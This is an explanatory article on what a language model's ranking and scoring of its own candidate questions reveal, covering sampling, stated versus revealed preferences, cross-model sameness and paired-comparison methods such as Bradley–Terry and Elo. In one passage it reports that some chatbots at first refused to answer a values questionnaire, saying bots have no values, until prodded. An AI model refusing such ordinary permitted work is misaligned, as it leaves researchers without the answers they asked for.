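# What a language model's ranking of its own questions shows about its priorities

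## The method and the terms needed to read its results

A language model is a computer program that continues text, writing its reply to a request one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained to hold a conversation. These models will answer almost any request, including questions about themselves. Some users ask a model to write a list of questions, then rank and score them, and people often read the result as a sign of what the model cares about.

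In a single chat, the user asks the model to write some questions, say five, which are called *candidate questions*. The user then asks for a *ranking*, an ordering of the list from first to last, and may name a *criterion*, the property to order by, such as importance, interest or the wish for an answer. Next, the user asks for a *rating*, a number for each question on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 10. Finally, the user draws a conclusion about the model from the numbers, and most of the difficulty lies in this step.

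Here is an invented example. A user asks a model for five questions it would like answered, then asks it to order them and score them from 1 to 10, without saying what the scores should measure. The model replies:

| Label | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | How can suffering best be reduced? | 10 |
| D | How can AI be kept safe? | 9 |
| A | Am I conscious? | 9 |
| C | What are the limits of mathematical proof? | 8 |
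| E | What do users most need? | 7 |

The model used only the top four points of the ten-point scale, from 7 to 10, so B's 10 is the top of a narrow band. The high scores are natural, since the model had just proposed every question as worth asking. The ranking also contains a distinction that the ratings lack, because D and A have the same rating but D is ranked above A. For both reasons, B's 10 is limited evidence that the model cares about suffering more than about anything else on the list, or perhaps more than about anything at all.

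### Where the numbers come from

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more probable the next time. People have written a great deal about suffering, consciousness and the dangers of AI, and a fair amount about which questions matter most. A model that had learned only the patterns in such writing could produce the invented list without caring about anything on it.

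*Post-training* comes afterwards. The developer trains the model further, largely on conversations and tasks. People or automatic graders mark its replies, and the training makes the kinds of reply that earn good marks more likely. This produces the *assistant persona*, the helpful and fairly even-tempered character a chatbot speaks as when it says "I". It is not obvious what that "I" refers to. In Kirgis's *Claude Opus 4.6 Takes a Values Questionnaire*, the model offered several candidates: the product that Anthropic's training shaped, whatever consistent dispositions came out of that training, or a performance of what Anthropic would like it to value. It called the second the most honest, though that judgement was also text in the persona's voice.

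When the model writes its reply, it computes a raw score for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This drawing is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters into it. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then the probability of that token is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

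Suppose the model can give B only a "10" or a "9", and the raw score for "10" is one unit higher. The model then writes "10" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. So at a temperature of 1, roughly one user in four would have seen B get a 9, tied with D and A, and would have seen no 10 at all.

The same thing happens to whole answers. The website Hard Prompts asked eight models, several times each, what kind of question they liked best. Four of the replies it prints open with the same sentence but then differ. One lists connections between disciplines among its favourites, while another leaves these out and includes simple explanations of complex ideas instead. The general view that puzzles are good and factual look-ups are dull varies much less between replies than the list of favourites.

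The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. In the invented chat, the model had already ranked B first when it scored B, so a score of 6 would have contradicted that ranking. B's first place and its score of 10 are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

### Three requests that sound alike

A user can ask a model which questions humans should ask, which questions it would like answered, or which questions it would like to be asked. These are often confused in casual use, but they ask for different things. A model can give good advice about what humans should ask without having any stake in the answers. Wanting a question answered implies that the model lacks the answer, but wanting to be asked it does not, since people enjoy questions they can answer well. For example, any current chatbot can competently explain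 the limits of mathematical proof, so Question C fits better on a list of questions the model would like to be asked than on a list of things it wants to find out.

All three kinds of request appear in informal trials on the web, which are useful mainly as illustrations. *Asking AI*, a post in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, had five chatbots list the ten most important questions that anyone could ask them but never has. Claude's questions were all about its own blind spots, training and possible inner states. Grok's were mostly about humanity, including education, shared purpose and the balance of freedom against survival. Perplexity's first question was what the model wishes humans would ask, which is itself a different version of the request. The five systems received the same prompt but seem to have interpreted it as different tasks. The post prints only one reply from each and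 gives no scores.

Opper's *What are some questions you would like someone to ask you?* is a web poll of 20 models about the questions they wish to be asked. Most replies name the model's reasoning, limits and ethics. According to the poll's headline, all 20 agreed on this, but Grok 4.3 said it would like to talk about its favourite books. Several models also justified their choices by saying that such questions build trust or prevent over-reliance. These are reasons to think a question is useful to the user, although the prompt was about something closer to what the model likes.

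Opper's *What's one question you wish you could ask* is the closest informal example of a model wanting something answered. Six models each wrote one question for other AI systems, and nearly all asked about the other system's inner workings or experience. The prompt largely determined that topic by specifying other AIs as the audience. If a user gets question A, on consciousness, from a similar prompt, its presence on the list is weaker evidence of the model's priorities than it would be if the prompt hadn't specified whom to ask.

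### Ranking a fixed list instead

Researchers who study models' values more often start from questions the model didn't write. Jordan Loewen-Colón, who teaches AI ethics at Queen's University in Canada, told Morantz in *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* that he and his colleagues gave nine chatbots the Core Values Finder, a questionnaire for measuring human values. The chatbots were the February 2025 versions, which are now several generations old. Most scored high on care for everyone and low on the desire for power. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek leaned towards following rules, while Grok and Llama leaned towards independence in thought and action.

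The instrument used for this was the PVQ-RR, the revised form of a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Respondents only rate the items, and the researcher uses those ratings to rank the values. In a shorter version that *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave to models, each item is a description, and the model rates how much it is "like you" on a scale from 1 to 6. For its human participants, *AI and My Values* (2026) averaged each person's ratings of the three items for each value, then subtracted the person's average over all 57 items to correct for people who rate everything high.

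Applying the same correction to the invented list, whose five scores average 8.6, gives B +1.4, D and A +0.4, C −0.6 and E −1.6. Despite its negative score, E may still rank above thousands of questions that never made the list, because the average covers only questions the model had picked as worth answering. The average means more on the PVQ-RR, because the items include things an assistant would hardly volunteer, such as power over others, and the model has to rate those too. Every model also rates the same items, so Claude's result can be compared with Grok's. When each model scores questions it wrote itself, one model's 10 has no fixed relation to another's.

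A self-written list can contain something that no psychologist thought of. Question C doesn't clearly fit any of the 19 human values, and Loewen-Colón told Morantz that an adequate picture of these systems would need far more than 19. A fixed list can also contain things other than values. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks prominent people, companies and countries by *paired comparison*, in which a model chooses between two of them at a time and its choices over thousands of pairs are combined into a ranking.

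Even with a fixed list, it is unclear what the answers reflect. In the podcast conversation *What AI Values with Jordan Loewen-Colón*, Loewen-Colón told Nevala that some of the nine chatbots at first refused to answer, saying that bots have no values, and did so only after some prodding. He suggested that the results most likely reflect the engineers' implicit values, but he had earlier spoken to Morantz of values embedded in the training data. Either explanation could be right, and questionnaire scores cannot show which.

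### Saying, choosing and measuring

A *stated preference* is what a model says it prefers when its answer has no consequences. B's 10 is at most a stated preference, and may not be one, since the user never said whether the number should express a preference or a judgement of quality. A *revealed preference* is what a model chooses when it must then carry out its choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this difference. The model sees two options, names one on the first line of its reply, and then has to do that task or answer that question. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same design, with the instruction "Pick one task to complete." The matching test for B would have the model choose between B and E and then answer the one it picks.

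Wang and colleagues take their logic from economics experiments that pay people real money. Here the only stake is the task itself, and a model may lose nothing by writing one answer rather than another. Still, their design links what the model says to something it then does, which a score in a table does not.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures stated preferences by having a model choose between two of 16 values without context, and "revealed" preferences by having it choose between actions in written dilemmas, where each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The dilemmas are more concrete, but the model never has to act on them, so both measures capture stated preferences by the definition above. Wang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han, which called a model's answers to trolley problems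 revealed preferences. The stricter usage seems better, since otherwise a finding that stated and revealed preferences agree might mean only that a model's answers to two kinds of question agree.

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it or changes details that should not matter. In the invented chat, B's score of 10 is reliable if B still gets it when the user runs the chat twenty times or lists the questions in another order before asking for scores. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable but not valid, because its reading stays the same when the temperature changes.

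Something similar could be true of B. In another informal poll by Opper, Grok 4.20 said that it wants to help people understand complex ideas and make decisions that reduce suffering. One would expect this answer from any system trained to be helpful, whatever else is true of it. If post-training has made reducing suffering a stock answer, B will score 10 on every run, and the score will reflect that training.

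Self-reports raise this worry with people too. *Value Portrait* (2025) gives the usual defence of using them, which is that people do not always act on their values, so observing their behaviour is not fully reliable either. It also argues that asking respondents how similar an item is to their own thoughts reduces the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. It treats the questionnaire scores as its human participants' true values, while acknowledging that people may lack insight into their own values. That assumption is much harder to justify for a model. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites several studies in which the values that models express on questionnaires frequently differ from those they show in open-ended conversation. Theories of human values define a value as a stable disposition that holds across situations, so a questionnaire score is poor evidence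 of one if the model shows different values outside the questionnaire.

So B's 10 alone shows only that the model wrote a 10 next to B in this chat, with these five questions on the page. Repeated runs could show that it tends to do so. A forced choice could show whether it also picks B when it has to answer. It is a stronger claim that the model has an *internal priority*, a lasting state that gives some ends more weight than others across its choices, and one table of scores is far from enough to support that.

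### What researchers have tested so far

The obvious study would repeat the whole procedure many times and then check the scores against what the model does. A short literature search in October 2026 found no such study, though one may well exist.

*Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, 2026) is the closest work to the list-writing half of the procedure. Wigler and Tsfasman had language models write ranked lists repeatedly, varying the wording and temperature, and measured which ideas kept appearing near the top. Most of their prompts have nothing to do with questions, but in one they show a model their own bank of questions and ask for up to 25 new ones, ordered from most to least important. In another, they ask what the research should investigate next. Both prompts resemble the first half of the procedure, except that the model sees the researchers' material first and orders its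 ideas without rating them from 1 to 10. Wigler and Tsfasman claim only to measure which ideas come up and how prominently.

Among behavioural studies, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to this method. They had models write freely, then used a language model to infer 20 questions that would prompt that writing. They combined these with 180 real questions from Quora, and each of 20 models chose between pairs of questions and answered the one it chose. The 20 questions therefore have some connection to what models write when left alone. But the models did not write these questions in order to have them answered, and they never scored them, so there were no scores to compare with the later choices.

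## How the list of questions is produced

A ranking orders only the questions on the list. In the invented chat, the model ranked E, on what users need, below the four other questions and wrote nothing about war. It never compared war with E, so the ranking doesn't show that it gives war a lower priority.

A model can leave a question off its list for ordinary reasons. If the user asks for five, the model stops at five. Sampling can produce a different set each time, and the questions already written affect the next one. After writing a question about keeping AI safe, a model will usually avoid a close variant, so it may write one about mathematics instead of one about AI and war.

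Suppose that a question turns up in a fraction $p$ of the lists a model would write for a given request. The chance that $n$ separate lists all lack it is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a question has probability $p=0.3$ of appearing in a list, a single list will omit it 70% of the time, but ten lists will all omit it only about 3% of the time. Most informal trials use one list per model, so they are very weak evidence about what a model leaves out.

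### What kinds of question models write

Most research on this subject gives a model some text and asks for questions about it. That is a narrower task than an open request, though it does reveal habits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, took 256 passages from Wikipedia and had each of four models write four questions per passage. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all now well behind the current ones. For comparison they used TriviaQA, a set of questions by quiz enthusiasts, and HotpotQA, whose questions came from paid online workers. GPT-4o then sorted all the questions into ten types, and these five show the largest differences on average:

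| Type of question | TriviaQA (people) | HotpotQA (people) | The four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did or made something | 34.2% | 39.7% | 9–15% |
| General knowledge, asked with "which" or "what" | 34.5% | 15.0% | 6–9% |
| A specific fact or figure | 10.5% | 9.5% | 18–31% |
| A description or explanation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 27–45% |
| The outcome of an event | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10–14% |

The models' questions were about as long as the human ones. The human questions averaged 14 words in one set and 18 in the other, and three of the models averaged between 15 and 18. (For Llama, the paper gives 23.6 words in one place and 18.5 in another.) The models' questions varied much less in length, and they needed longer answers. Even after Zhang and colleagues shortened the answers as far as they could without lowering their quality, the averages ranged from 7 to 14 words, compared with about two in the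 human answer keys. The mix of question types changed little when the request was reworded in two ways.

Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of human questions. Quiz writers want short answers that are easy to check, while people writing down what they most want to know may well ask for explanations too. Still, four of the five questions on the invented list need long explanations, and one could have guessed that from the models' habits without assuming they care about anything.

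*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jung, Mun and colleagues, used a more natural setting. The study gave models posts from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum, and compared the questions in the models' replies with those in people's comments. The six models were OLMo 2 13B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3. When they asked questions at all, they relied heavily on rhetorical questions and requests for information, and they almost never challenged what the poster had said. Five of the six differed significantly from people in their mix of questions, but 9 of the 15 pairs of models did not differ significantly from each other.

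When Jung and colleagues encouraged the models to ask questions where needed, the share of requests for information rose, at most to 85 percentage points above the human share. The models' questions were also more often about the user's preferences or feelings than people's were. So question E could be on the invented list simply because chatbots tend to ask about the user.

Models differ somewhat in the style of questions they write. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) examined model-written questions that a planned knowledge base should be able to answer, and found that their complexity varied with both the model and the subject.

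Two studies come closer to measuring curiosity. In an early one, *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, Javaji and Zhu (2024) told models to imagine being a person who sees a statement for the first time, and to write the top five questions that would come to mind. Other models scored the questions for relevance, coherence and diversity. The largest models tested, such as GPT-4, did well, but so did the much smaller Phi-2. Javaji and Zhu say this measures a model's ability to seek knowledge. But the models asked questions because the prompt told them to, and a model could get top marks by imitating a curious newcomer well.

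The procedure in the other study, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025), sounds much like the one in the invented chat, but its models never ranked their own questions. The researchers told six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Llama 3) to answer as someone from a given country. In one task, the models wrote questions on a topic that the researchers chose. In a separate task, they ranked 16 topics by how curious people in that country would be about them.

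To compare the models with people, Borah and colleagues counted how many questions people from each of 18 countries had posted on each topic on Yahoo! Answers. The models' topic rankings bore little relation to these counts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the smaller Llama model scored 0.17 and the other five scored below zero, with GPT-4o lowest at −0.29. The models tended to put family and entertainment near the top, while people asked more about the arts, beauty and business. The number of questions people post is only a rough guide to what interests them, since some topics produce more problems to ask about. A model that answers as an Argentinian is also guessing what interests Argentinians. The study suggests that a model can be quite wrong about what people are curious about, but it doesn't show what the model would ask if it weren't answering as someone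 from a particular country.

### How alike different models' answers are

If a list expressed one model's own concerns, one would expect another company's model to write a noticeably different one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how far this holds for open-ended requests in general. They took 100 requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. A program turned each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

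$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For one model answering one request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models even wrote the same motto word for word.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge in the revised paper that this is not a matched baseline, because answers to different requests are about different things. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looks at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, and finds that 20% to 32% of these pairs score above 0.8. The original answers score above 0.8 two or three times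 as often, so some of their similarity is real. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, and people asked for a motto about wealth and success might also give rather similar answers.

Both studies also asked models for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 replies from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and about 80% of them compared time to a river. Most of the rarer comparisons came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, 85% chose the river. A request for five questions makes every model give several answers, so the later questions in a list might vary more than the first. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, which is another reason not to treat a missing question as one that the model would never ask.

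*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 questions and found that their answers were similar in meaning but different in wording, across all the types of question it tested. Two lists can therefore be worded quite differently and still contain much the same questions.

In a recent informal test, models agreed strongly even when asked for their own view. According to Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans*, the website ModelCompare asked 12 models, three times each, for their own most controversial opinion about humans. It published the results on 22 October 2026. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 35 answers collected, 29 made the same point, that humans care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. Every model made it at least once, and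 seven made it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 said in one answer that people are kinder than they believe, but made the common point in its other two. The test was small, the prompt was provocative, and ModelCompare grouped the answers by hand into broad themes, so the count of 29 is approximate, though it would have to be far too high for the agreement to disappear.

### Why agreement weakens the evidence

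Suppose someone takes B's presence on a list as a sign that this particular model has a special concern with suffering. How much B's presence should count depends on how often B would turn up without that concern:

$$\frac{P(\text{concern}\mid B)}{P(\text{no concern}\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid\text{concern})}{P(B\mid\text{no concern})}\times\frac{P(\text{concern})}{P(\text{no concern})}$$

If models without the concern write B in 90% of lists, then finding B in a list multiplies the odds that the model has the concern by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If they wrote it in only 5% of lists, and models with the concern wrote it in 60%, the odds would rise twelvefold. These figures are invented, but any question that nearly every chatbot writes is weak evidence of a concern.

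The models may agree simply because they learned from much the same text. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data, or training on text that other models wrote, as possible causes of the sameness they found, though they say the exact causes remain unclear. The agreement could also mean that all the models share the concern, much as nearly all people dislike pain. Even then, B would not show how this model differs from its competitors.

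An unusual question is better evidence of something particular to the model, though not necessarily of a concern. Claude's remark about human kindness might reflect how Anthropic trained its persona, or it might have appeared by chance in one of three draws.

### How the written list affects later choices

So far, the evidence has been about writing the list. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) covers both the writing of a list and the choices made afterwards. It uses numbers, baby names and fictional city names, all much simpler than questions, and only the city names came from a model. "Bouba" and "kiki" are made-up words that stand for soft and sharp sounds, and softer-sounding names tended to win.

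Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 200 city names in one list, and the researchers removed a duplicate, which left 199. They paired each city with two others at random and asked a judging model which city in each pair it preferred. They had a language model paraphrase this question until they had 50 wordings. They presented each pair under every wording and in both orders, because models often favour an option for its place in the prompt. Each judge therefore made nearly 20,000 choices. The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, although the study's table of city results leaves out Qwen.

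Gemini wrote the list in runs, each on one theme. Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell appear in a row, and elsewhere there are 24 mythical beasts and 18 towns from the computer game The Sims 4. Blumer and colleagues note that newer models sometimes go further and divide a long list into themed groups without being asked. The run on seasons stopped at four because there are only four seasons, so the number of items on a theme is a poor measure of interest in it.

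These themes affected the choices. Under nearly every wording, ancient cities, mythological places and the Sims towns won more often than random groups of cities would have, while names based on medieval trades or chess lost more often. To check whether the themes were just a product of list order, the researchers shuffled the list five times and had a model sort the cities again. The new groupings matched the original ones moderately well, scoring 0.50 to 0.65 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

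The effect of a city's position in the list is much less clear. One passage of the paper describes a preference for names generated earlier, but the reported win rates slightly favour later ones. The earlier city in a pair won 44% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, 42% with Gemini 3 Flash, 49% with Claude and 48% with GPT-5 Mini, and none of these differs significantly from 50% after correction for the number of tests. Within a theme, earlier names did slightly better, winning at most 56% of the time, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The judges never saw the list, so position could affect their choices only through the kind of name that Gemini wrote early or late. The three favoured themes all come after position 140 and the two disfavoured ones before position 120, which might be enough to explain why later names won slightly more often.

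In the invented chat, by contrast, the whole list was already written when the model ranked it. A question's position in the list could affect its ranking more there, but this study can't show how much.

Wording also changed the outcome, sometimes for an obvious reason. When asked which of two cities it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. This is a concern for anyone who asks a model to put questions in order, since "put first" is a natural way to phrase the request. Other wordings had effects that the researchers could not explain. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of wording accounted for 16% of the variance in the city results, about as much as the choice of which two cities to compare (17%). For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 1% and 28%, so some models are far less sensitive to wording than others.

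Only one of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written the list. The other four chose among another model's ideas, unlike a chatbot that a user asks to write questions and then rank them. All the cities also came from a single list, and a second list from Gemini might have had other themes. Questions probably come in themed runs too, with several on consciousness followed by several on AI safety, but the study didn't test questions.

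### Building a fixed pool of questions

Most of these problems have a fairly simple remedy, which is to separate the writing from the ranking and do each of them many times. The researcher begins by asking for the list in many separate chats, using several wordings of the request. Wigler and Tsfasman already collect repeated lists in this way. The next step is to merge questions that mean the same and count how many lists contain each one. Continuing the invented example, forty lists of five might give these counts, with a new question F that the first chat never produced:

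| Label | Question | Lists containing it (of 40) | Place in the first chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | How can suffering best be reduced? | 36 | 1 |
| A | Am I conscious? | 31 | 3 |
| D | How can AI be kept safe? | 28 | 2 |
| F | How can wars be prevented? | 14 | missing |
| C | What are the limits of mathematical proof? | 11 | 4 |
| E | What do users most need? | 4 | 5 |

F was missing from the first chat, but the model writes it far more often than E, which was there by luck. If a question appears in a fraction $f$ of $n$ lists, the standard error of that fraction is $\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$. F appears in 35% of the forty lists, with a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so we can't reliably distinguish its frequency from C's. The counts measure only how readily the model produces a question. It might rank F above B when it sees both, which would be a separate finding.

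Merging takes some judgement. "Am I conscious?" and "Do I have experiences?" probably belong together, but "Can any machine be conscious?" is about machines in general and should stay separate. Schaeffer and colleagues often found different ideas above a similarity of 0.8, so a program that merges everything above that mark would make many mistakes. Two people could merge the questions independently, then compare results. They should finish before anyone sees a ranking, or they may be tempted to merge in whatever way gives the neater result.

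The merged questions form a fixed pool, which every later test uses with the same wording. It makes sense to add questions that the model didn't write, because it can rank a question last only if that question is in the pool. These can come from people and other models, or from the questions that Wang and colleagues inferred from models' free writing.

For the ranking, the researcher shuffles the pool each time to break up the themed runs, and starts a new chat to keep the model's earlier lists and scores out of its context. Here too, several wordings are better than one. In an earlier version of their data, Blumer and colleagues looked for the single ordering of baby names that best fitted a model's choices. When they took the majority choice across all 50 wordings, 7% of the choices contradicted that ordering, compared with 10% to 28% for nearly all the individual wordings.

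Even in a new chat, a model may favour text in its own style. If it ranks its own questions above other models' questions on the same subjects, the researcher could rewrite the whole pool in one plain style and see whether the advantage goes away.

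## From scores to an ordering

A model can order a fixed pool of questions by rating each question, ranking the whole pool at once, or choosing between two questions at a time. These methods can give different orderings, even for the same model and questions.

Much of the evidence on turning scores into an ordering comes from *judging*, where a model assesses other models' answers. A judge reports which answer is better rather than which it would like, so these studies test measurement methods but show little about a model's priorities.

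### Ratings bunch near the top

In the invented chat, the model gave five questions only four different scores, with D (on AI safety) and A (on consciousness) tied at 9. If a model scores a pool of 20 questions with only those four numbers, at least one number must go to five or more questions.

Models bunch their scores in other studies too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two of the judge models gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost an earlier comparison. When a judge scored the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the scores differed from its most frequent one. People also bunch their ratings. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), Autenrieth asked 23 experts to rate 48 principles for AI in teaching on a 9-point scale, and the typical rating was 9 in seven of the eight subject areas.

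The steps of the scale also have no fixed size. A model might give a 10 to anything above a certain level and a 9 to anything in the band below it, but those bands may not be equally wide. The top band has no upper limit, so two questions with a 10 could be far apart. Averaging or subtracting scores, as in the earlier correction that gave B (on suffering) +1.4, treats every step as the same size.

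Scores given after a ranking may also just copy it, since the model can produce 10, 9, 9, 8, 7 by counting down its own list. To check for this, a researcher could show the model a shuffled order as if it were the model's own ranking and ask for scores. If the scores match the false order, they add no information to the ranking. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have the model score each question alone in a new chat.

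### Full rankings depend on the list

A full ranking has no ties and takes only one request. It orders every pair of questions on the list, which for 20 questions means 190 pairs. But all 190 results come from a single reply, and they don't show how strongly the model favored one question over the other.

The order of two questions can also depend on what else is on the list, which *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) calls choice-set sensitivity. The paper tests for this by showing a judge two sets of three answers that differ only in the third, and checking whether the order of the first two reverses. In the running example, a model might rank B above D when the third question is C, on mathematical proof, but D above B when it is F, on preventing wars. A question on war might make the model think about large-scale dangers, which would favour D, the question on AI safety.

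Paired comparisons avoid this problem because each request includes only two questions. Repeating a comparison also shows how often the model picks each question, which indicates how strong the preference is. The main drawback is that this method takes many more requests.

### Where ratings and choices disagree

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of the two methods, using two older OpenAI models as judges. For each of 29 tasks, each judge chose between two answers 50 times and scored each answer alone 50 times from 1 to 10. One set of answers averaged 9.3 and the other 9.4. The mean scores of the two answers to a task differed by an average of only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the judges chose fairly consistently, and about 86% of choices matched the same judge's majority verdict on that pair.

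Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice creates false certainty about differences too small for the judge to detect. But the scale may be too coarse to record differences that the judge can detect.

The scores give some support to this second reading. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so an 8 and a 9 from one run are hard to tell apart. Averaging 50 scores shrinks the margin for the gap between two answers to roughly 0.24, so a gap of 0.36 could be real. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored significantly higher across all the tasks. That test could find no significant difference even if every task had a clear winner, as long as each set won about equally often.

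*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, has a clearer example of a coarse scale. One judge gave a louder version of a recording exactly the same scores as the original, but preferred the louder version about 59% of the time when it compared the two. For individual recordings, the scores were only weakly related to the paired choices.

Ratings do much better when the items differ widely. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared a Qwen model's direct scores for texts with an ordering built from people's paired comparisons. On one dataset the rank correlation was 0.91, slightly above the 0.85 for human experts' direct scores, though some individual pairs still came out very differently. The study measured a property of texts, and its paired comparisons came from people, so it doesn't show that a model's own ratings and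 choices agree. But it suggests that ratings can separate a question the model values from one it finds pointless. They are less useful for ordering a list the model wrote itself, because it has already judged every question there worth asking.

### Turning choices into strengths

The *Bradley–Terry model* is a formula that turns the results of paired comparisons into an ordering. It gives each question $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and predicts how often $i$ beats $j$:

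$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}},\qquad \beta_i=\ln s_i$$

Suppose that a model compares each pair of B, D and C 30 times. B beats D 20 times, D beats C 20 times, and B beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4 for B, 2 for D and 1 for C reproduce all three results:

| Pair | Predicted win rate | Predicted wins in 30 | Observed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against D | 4/(4+2) = 67% | 20 | 20 |
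| D against C | 2/(2+1) = 67% | 20 | 20 |
| B against C | 4/(4+1) = 80% | 24 | 24 |

The third pair tests the formula, because the other two already imply that B is four times as strong as C. If B had won 15 or 29 of its comparisons with C, the result would have contradicted the formula. Real results rarely fit this well, so software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

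Only the ratios between strengths matter, since strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions. So B's strength describes how B does against D and C. It doesn't show whether the model cares about any of them, because one question would rank first even in a pool of 20 dull ones.

The *Elo scale*, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths in more convenient units:

$$R_i=400\log_{10}s_i+c,\qquad P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

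The constant $c$ sets the arbitrary zero point. Doubling the strength adds $400\log_{10}2$, or about 120 points, so if C is at 0, D is at 120 and B at about 241. A gap of 600 points gives odds of $10^{600/400}$, or about 32 to 1, a win rate of 97%. Wang and colleagues required models to answer the question they chose, and typically found a gap of more than 600 points between a model's most and least preferred categories of question.

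| Elo gap | Win rate of the stronger question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |

In this example, B, D and C had ratings of 10, 9 and 8, and their strengths are also evenly spaced, but this isn't guaranteed. If B had beaten D only 16 times in 30 and D had beaten C 27 times in 30, B would be about 23 points stronger than D, and D about 380 points stronger than C, even if the model had still rated them 10, 9 and 8.

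Thirty comparisons per pair also leave a lot of uncertainty. Fitting the formula to all 90 results puts B about 120 points above D, with a 95% margin of error of about 110 points. So B probably beats D more often than not, but the size of its lead is very unclear.

### Thurstone's alternative

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. It treats the value of each option as varying from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The option with the higher value on that occasion wins, so

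$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this formula to study the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They let each outcome have its own $\sigma$, so the model's choices could be more variable about some outcomes than others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version with $\sigma=1$ for every item.

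With $\sigma=1$, the running example gives almost the same result. If B beats D two to one and D beats C two to one, each pair's means are about 0.61 apart. B and C are then 1.22 apart, which predicts a win rate of 80.6% for B, or 24.2 wins in 30. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 24, so no realistic number of comparisons would show which formula is better here.

Both formulas assume that all the choices come from a single ordering, with some noise. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) find in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a mixture of several orderings often predicts the choices better.

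### Correcting for position

*Position bias* is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared pairs of passages for their relevance to a search. Swapping the order of the passages changed the verdict on about 24% to more than 45% of pairs, depending on the model, and did so more often when the passages were close in relevance.

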